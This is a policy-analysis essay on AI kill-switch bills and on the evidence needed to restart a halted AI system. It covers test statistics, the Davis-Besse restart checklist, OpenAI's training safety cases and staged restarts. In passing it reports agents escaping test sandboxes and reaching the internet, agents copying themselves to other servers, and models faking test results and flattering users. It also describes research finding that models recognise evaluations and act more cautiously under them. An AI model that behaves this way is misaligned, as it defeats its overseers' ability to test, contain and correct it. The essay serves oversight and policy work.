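The lack of a process for restarting is a serious gap in the draft. The petition and the court case let a company argue that the order was wrong when the Secretary issued it. A company that accepts the order and spends a month on repairs would have missed the 48-hour deadline, and the draft gives it no right to a decision on restarting and no list of what it must demonstrate. The Secretary could presumably lift the order, but a cautious official could leave a sound system off indefinitely, and one under political pressure could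 restore a dangerous system without explaining why. The FAA, by contrast, published what each 737 MAX needed before it could fly again.

The draft also would not have covered Fable 5, the case its sponsors cite. Tom's Hardware reports that their press release mentions the government's use of export law against the model. Fable 5's fault was that people could get around its classifiers, which doesn't fit any of the four kinds of incident. The model was also three days old, and the revenue test, read literally, would exempt a new model until the year after it had earned $500 million, although CISA could change this by rule. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an OpenAI test.

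### The Senate's emergency button

Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would also require a kill switch for advanced models sold in the United States. He said the companies would decide whether to use the switch, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

Leaving the switch to companies is faster, because a developer can see its own alerts, whereas Homeland Security might not hear of an incident for 15 days. But developers have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI, whose responders let a run continue in June despite an alert. The two bills could work together, with the company expected to act first and the government able to order a halt if it doesn't. Kennedy's bill alone would give every large developer a switch, but nobody outside the company could make it use the switch.

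On 16 September Kennedy sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, leaving the bill to the Senate's slower ordinary procedure. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu wanted a vote before the Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to introduce the bill again. By then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls, which may improve the bill's chances.

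### Objections to a kill switch

Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before regulating it so broadly, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay. H.R. 9917 mostly avoids being too broad because few systems meet both of its thresholds. A small prescription tool that runs on a large model would not need its own switch, though it would stop working if the model did.

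Businesses worry more about that dependence than about the switch itself. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who warns that a shutdown could disrupt companies' work overnight and cause economic harm if the government used it too aggressively or without clear standards. The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows that such disruption can happen without a kill-switch law. H.R. 9917 might reduce it, since the bill would let the government order a milder measure and would require a company to warn its users where practicable. However, the bill only requires CISA to *consider* a graduated framework, so Congress could better address Barlet's concern by making the framework compulsory.

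Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks, so someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This is true of models that people can download, because a switch at the developer's headquarters would not affect downloaded copies. It is less true of models that run only on servers belonging to the developer or its partners, as Anthropic demonstrated in June. Stopping even those models completely takes preparation, as OpenAI found in July.

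Many organisations that use agents could not stop them on their own. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% reported no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security software and has an interest in a high figure. The 79% may include organisations with an untested shutdown procedure, but such a procedure is little better than none. A developer's kill switch would be a poor substitute, since stopping one company's faulty agent would mean cutting off that company's whole account or even every other customer.

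Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the person who decides and lists what that person can shut off, but it is much vaguer about when. Models have flattered users and faked test results without their developers intending it, and a strict reader could call either one an unintended goal and therefore a loss of control. The Secretary's orders would have to be proportionate, but a narrower definition of loss of control would also limit when the Secretary could issue them.

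### Perez's count of incidents and laws

People may not press a stop button even when it is obvious and they have a clear legal right to. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, describes the case of Steven McCluskey, who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and was caught in the steps by his shirt. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes. Any of them could have pressed a marked stop button, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. McCluskey died ten days later. Perez concludes that a stop is an institutional practice as well as a device, and that it depends on who has the authority to act, what evidence justifies acting, and whose knowledge counts.

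Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently code about 1,400 reported AI incidents under a protocol fixed in advance. Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the models also coded what was missing. This was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents.

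Fixing the protocol beforehand is good practice because it prevents a researcher from adjusting the categories until they give a pleasing result. Using models from two laboratories guards against the quirks of either one, but both models can still agree on a wrong answer. If a news report describes a chatbot's bad advice but omits that the company switched it off the next day, both will probably find no stop.

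The 80% also doesn't measure the share of dangerous faults that go unstopped, because faults stopped in time seldom become reported incidents. Suppose 5,000 systems develop dangerous faults and people stop 4,000 of them before any harm. The other 1,000 become incidents, and people stop 200 of those after the harm has begun. A study of the incidents would find that 80% were never stopped, although the 800 unstopped faults are only 16% of the original 5,000.

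Judging what was missing is harder than judging whether a stop occurred. A coder has to decide whether someone had the legal power and the technical means to stop the system, and news reports rarely include either fact. The split between legal and technical gaps is still plausible. Any employee with the right password can take a defamatory chatbot offline, so if it stays up, that is probably because nobody was legally required to remove it. An agent that has started copies of itself on other servers may keep running even when everyone agrees that it should stop. If the split is right, a duty to maintain a shutdown capability, as in H.R. 9917, would help most with agents and do little about harmful chatbots that their owners could already switch off.

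Perez's survey of the law is easier to check because anyone can read the same documents. It covers 40 instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Completeness is a demanding standard, and the EU Act does address what to preserve, since it forbids altering a system before informing the authorities. The finding about resumption is convincing, and H.R. 9917 as drafted would not change it.

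Perez proposes a duty to maintain the means to stop an agent at every site where someone could halt it, legal access for authorities and independent evaluators to the evidence they need, and fallbacks that don't rely on AI in case a stop fails. Governments would also get emergency authority over infrastructure, which could include ordering a cloud company to cut off the computers an agent runs on. That would reach copies that the developer cannot find or refuses to stop. But the cloud company can see that a customer's machines are busy, not what the agent is doing with them, so the developer should first have a chance to bring the agent to a safe state.

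## How much evidence a restart needs

The laws on stopping AI systems do not specify how much evidence should be enough to restart one. Statistics gives part of the answer, at least for faults that repeated tests can reveal.

### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose a repaired agent completes 100 test tasks without a failure. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would do the same about 90% of the time, so the result barely distinguishes a sound repair from one that leaves a 1-in-1,000 fault in place.

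If an agent fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reject a failure rate of *p* or worse with 95% confidence, testers need enough tasks that an agent that bad would get through all of them only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, *n* is about 3,000. The 95% means that the procedure rejects a bad system at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how plausible it was before the tests that the agent was good enough.

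The testers need about 4,750 tasks to support the same claim if the agent fails once, and about 6,300 if it fails twice. They have to decide in advance how many failures to allow, because a team that extends the test after each failure until the total looks acceptable will pass bad systems more than 5% of the time.

For rare and serious failures, the amount of testing needed becomes impractical. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for every road death. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do at least as well, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars travelling day and night at an average of 25 mph would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, the RAND study by Kalra and Paddock that produced the figure, concludes that test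 driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

### What a repair does to the old record

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, agreeing with that conclusion. He adds that the calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A repair breaks this assumption. If an agent completed 10,000 tasks with one failure and its engineers then changed it, the record describes the agent before the change. Knight Capital's old Power Peg function became dangerous in this way when Knight moved a piece of code and didn't retest the function.

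But discarding the whole record seems too strict when the change is small and well understood. Bayesian statistics can combine earlier confidence with new tests, but the standard version needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend so many numbers. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with "conservative Bayesian inference", which requires only the beliefs an assessor can justify and assumes the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

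Suppose an assessor has some confidence that a repaired agent fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, but no opinion about its failure rate if that belief is wrong. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the agent fails at most once in 1,000 tasks. The pessimistic assumption is that a bad agent fails only slightly more than once in 1,000 tasks, because testing is least likely to reveal that such an agent misses the target.

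| Confidence before the tests | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Prior confidence can replace thousands of tests, so it needs its own evidence, such as a design review. Boeing's engineers, for example, were wrongly confident that pilots would correct MCAS in time.

Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao showed in *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced by a thought-to-be-better one* (2020) that using the old system's record as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new one is certain to be better. Suppose an assessor thinks the old agent is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 tasks or once in 100. If it completes 300 tasks without failing, the assessor can be 95% confident in the lower rate, because an agent with the higher rate would probably have failed by then. Now suppose a repair improves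 the higher rate to once in 500 but leaves the lower rate unchanged. If the repaired agent completes 300 tasks without failing, the assessor can be only 64% confident in the lower rate, because an agent that fails once in 500 tasks has a better than even chance of completing 300 without failing.

These calculations also assume that the tests are independent. An agent that sorts the same inbox 3,000 times has passed something closer to one test than to 3,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows how to allow for doubt about this assumption. It finds that an assessor who starts with weak evidence and reasons conservatively may lose confidence as successful tests accumulate. A long series of successes could mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests are so alike that one success almost guarantees the next. The paper therefore recommends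 that assessors gather enough other evidence before they begin operational testing.

### Testing the repair, its side effects and the stop

How much evidence a given number of clean runs provides also depends on what the tests contain. For example, an agent might pay a supplier twice because the same invoice arrived in two emails, and its engineers might then add a check for repeated invoice numbers.

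The engineers should first reproduce the fault by testing the unrepaired agent. If it pays the invoice only once, they have not recreated the conditions that caused the fault, and a clean result from the repaired version is not evidence that the repair worked. If the unrepaired version pays twice in 40 of 100 attempts and the repaired version never does, the repair has clearly had an effect. The same fault may still occur in a slightly different form, for instance when someone types the invoice number with an extra space.

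Regression tests check whether the repair has broken something that used to work. For example, the new check might block a legitimate second instalment that carries the same invoice number. These tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to list, which is a serious limitation for a language model because retraining it to remove one behaviour can change others that seem unrelated.

Engineers also have to look for related faults. If the agent paid twice because it lost track of what it had already done, it may also issue duplicate refunds. This search depends on a correct diagnosis and on the skill of the people or systems doing it, and extra information makes it more thorough. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that before the October restart, OpenAI's researchers gave code and hints to the agents that attacked its environments.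 Agents that can't find an exit with that help are less likely to find one without it.

The stop mechanism also needs testing, because it is the fallback if the repair fails. OpenAI's automatic stop did not work on 20 September, which Exame says caused confusion during the response. The company has since built a "Control Room" that it says can stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not rely on each experiment having its own shutdown code.

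Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but it counts only the time after somebody gives the instruction, and much of the delay in September may have come before that. An agent that performs 20 actions a second would still perform 700 more in 35 seconds. Only an unannounced drill would measure the whole response, and stopping one agent wouldn't show that the staff could stop a thousand.

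### When a model can recognise a test

Test results predict how a system will behave at work only if it behaves the same way in tests. A language model may behave differently, because tests often have recognisable features, such as invented company names or an obvious temptation to cheat. If the model acts more carefully when those features are present, it will fail less often in tests than at work. This can happen without any intention to deceive, for example because training rewarded careful behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

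In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware of being evaluated. The models in both studies are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably recognise tests at least as well.

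Clean test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never fails those. In 3,000 clean tests, only about 300 could have revealed a fault, so the results support a failure rate below roughly 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about its behaviour in real use.

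OpenAI now recommends that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A threshold is useful only if the developer can measure recognition. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested will miss cases where the model recognises the test but doesn't mention it. Testers can also compare results from obviously artificial tests with those from tests built on real work. If the model fails more often in the realistic tests, they should discount the artificial ones. After an incident, testers also need new scenarios, because a model retrained on the original scenario may have learned to recognise it.

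### The restart checklist at Davis-Besse

Test results alone don't show whether an organisation is ready to restart. The two-year shutdown of Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, shows how a regulator can make a wider judgement. In March 2002, during a refuelling stop, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

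The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) barred the owner, FirstEnergy, from restarting the reactor without the agency's approval. The NRC's *EA-03-214* recounts that the agency set up an oversight panel on 29 April 2002 and issued a restart checklist on 16 August. FirstEnergy had to resolve every issue on the list before the NRC would consider a restart. Besides the new lid, the list covered the causes of the damage, other safety systems, and whether equipment and operators were ready. Nuclear Engineering International reports that FirstEnergy had to show it had dealt with problems in its management and safety culture.

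The NRC's *Restart Action Matrix* (2004) was a more detailed working list behind the checklist. Its final version ran to 47 pages and linked each issue to a checklist item, a responsible person, a plan and a record of how the panel closed it. For example, stains on the bottom of the reactor vessel meant that it might be leaking there too. FirstEnergy could not choose its own standard for success, because the NRC's reactor office had to approve the criteria for an acceptable result. An inspector also had to examine a test at the plant's normal operating pressure and temperature. The panel closed the item in November 2003.

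FirstEnergy had hoped to restart in April 2003. The panel did not recommend approval until 26 February 2004, in its chairman's memorandum, *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Grobe, 2004). The NRC lifted its restriction on 8 March. The panel did not make the final decision. Under a later edition of the agency's manual (NRC, 2006), the regional administrator decides whether to approve a restart, and the director of the reactor office must concur. Oversight continued after the restart. The NRC's *Plant Status Update and Restart Approval* (2004) lists enhanced oversight and an order among the conditions, and the order required annual independent assessments of the plant.

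An outside regulator can still give too much weight to the cost of a halt. In 2001, before anyone had found the cavity, NRC staff wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made that decision largely out of concern about the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The checklist, drawn up after the damage was known, made a similar compromise harder because the NRC would have had to leave a listed item visibly open to make one.

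### Safety cases for training runs

A checklist records whether people have dealt with known issues. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it has to explain why the evidence is sufficient. For Summer Yue's inbox agent, the claim might be that it can't delete mail without her approval. The argument would be that the mail server rejects any deletion she hasn't confirmed, whatever the agent does. The evidence would be the server's settings and 1,000 rejected attempts. Without the argument, those rejections would give little reason to expect the server to reject a different kind of attempt.

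On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for applying this method to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the main steps:

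1. The training team documents how it has reduced misbehaviour through training, how it contains the model and how it monitors the run.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for gaps and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
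4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during the run, it pauses automatically.
5. If new information invalidates the case, such as a newly found security hole, OpenAI starts to suspend every affected run.

The last step goes further than the EU AI Act and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which mostly require a new assessment when somebody has changed the system. Under OpenAI's guidelines, learning something new about an unchanged system is enough to require one. The vetoes are also stricter than a majority vote, but everyone who holds one works for the company that pays for the delay. 卜 reports that auditors should get enough access to check the case, but that access alone would not let them stop the run.

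Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* before these guidelines appeared, but their critique of earlier proposals is a good test of them. They come from safety engineering, where a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term but mostly use it to justify releasing a finished model, which is considered safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. They acknowledge that some proposals go further, including Buhl and colleagues' *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which covers decisions to develop a system as well as to deploy it.

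OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection. They apply during training and include design decisions, such as repairing tasks that reward cheating and hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. The evidence for containment still consists largely of failed attempts to escape. That may be unavoidable for now, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its training plan as precisely as engineers can calculate the stress on a turbine blade before they build it.

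Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages of development, because the stages affect one another. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. According to the post, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing during training and more on the model's alignment as its access widens. A reviewer might reasonably approve a model whose alignment is doubtful if it has no internet access. If the next reviewer treats that approval as proof of alignment, the model could get internet access with the doubt unresolved.

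Another danger is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for a document that merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues connect this to a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of arguing for a conclusion. OpenAI's dissent report is a sensible response, provided its writer has time to do the work and doesn't depend on the training team for promotion. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of "risk cases", which are arguments that a system is dangerous, and note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. A dissent report is more limited, because its writer looks for flaws in one particular argument.

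OpenAI's guidelines seem weakest on how much risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues treat setting that level as a normal part of risk management, but neither 卜 nor The Indian Express describes a set level in the guidelines. Without one, the three leaders with vetoes may apply different standards, and each may relax theirs as a halt continues. OpenAI resumed training three days after it published the guidelines, and it is unclear whether anyone wrote a full safety case or a dissent report for that restart.

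### The cost of waiting

Long halts are expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter requirements in August caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. Halts can also hinder safety research, which often needs the same models and computers. People who normally use a halted system may have to rely on a worse alternative, such as a tired doctor without a working detection tool.

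Waiting is worthwhile as long as further tests prevent more expected harm than the delay causes. In a hypothetical example, a company loses $1 million for each week its system is off. The repair has a 10% chance of being faulty, in which case a restart will cause $50 million of damage. A week of tests has a 50% chance of revealing a faulty repair.

| Week of tests | Chance of a faulty repair at the start | Expected damage avoided | Cost of the week |
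|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Second, after a clean week | 5.3% | $1.3 million | $1 million |
| Third, after two clean weeks | 2.7% | $0.7 million | $1 million |

The company should test for two weeks and then restart. But if it would pay for only $10 million of the damage and outsiders would bear the rest, the first week of tests saves the company only $0.5 million. It has a financial reason to restart at once, even if its engineers fully agree about the risk. This incentive is a strong argument for giving an outside body a say over restarts that could harm outsiders.

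Each additional week of a pause can put a company further behind its competitors. OpenAI has complained that it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed common standards that would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. They did not specify who would enforce this. A shared standard could reduce the disadvantage of being cautious, but only if somebody can check that rivals are following it.

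### Restarting in steps

In a staged restart, the system does some useful work while it produces evidence, so less is lost by waiting. Staging also helps with test awareness, since the first stage consists of real tasks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini analysed this approach in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety* (2022) and found it largely sound under the right conditions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) likewise calculates the lowest probability, consistent with an assessor's limited beliefs, that software will handle a given number of future tasks.

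Suppose there is good evidence for 90% confidence that a repair has removed a fault completely. If it hasn't, nobody knows how often the fault will occur. The agent then completes 1,000 real tasks without a failure. On the most pessimistic assumption about the failure rate, the risk in the next stage depends on its size:

| Length of next stage | Highest chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
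| 100 tasks | 0.4% |
| 1,000 tasks | 2.6% |
| 10,000 tasks | 7.3% |

If the agent had gone straight to full use, the chance of a failure could have been as high as 10%. The stages make a fault more likely to appear while the agent is still handling few tasks and can do only limited damage, but they don't make a faulty repair any less likely.

These figures apply only if the next stage involves the same kind of work. If the agent has only drafted payments so far, 1,000 clean drafts provide little evidence about how it will behave once it can send money. Uber's tests at 25 mph were similarly weak evidence about driving at 45 mph. It is therefore better to increase the number of tasks and the agent's permissions at different times, and to treat the agent as a partly new system each time it gains a permission.

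The people in charge should also write down beforehand how long each stage lasts, what result allows the next one, who approves it, and what would send the agent back to an earlier stage. Otherwise, after 900 clean tasks and one ambiguous failure, a team eager to finish can easily decide that the failure doesn't count. If the failure turns out to be the original fault, the repair hasn't worked, and the count of clean tasks restarts from zero after the next repair.
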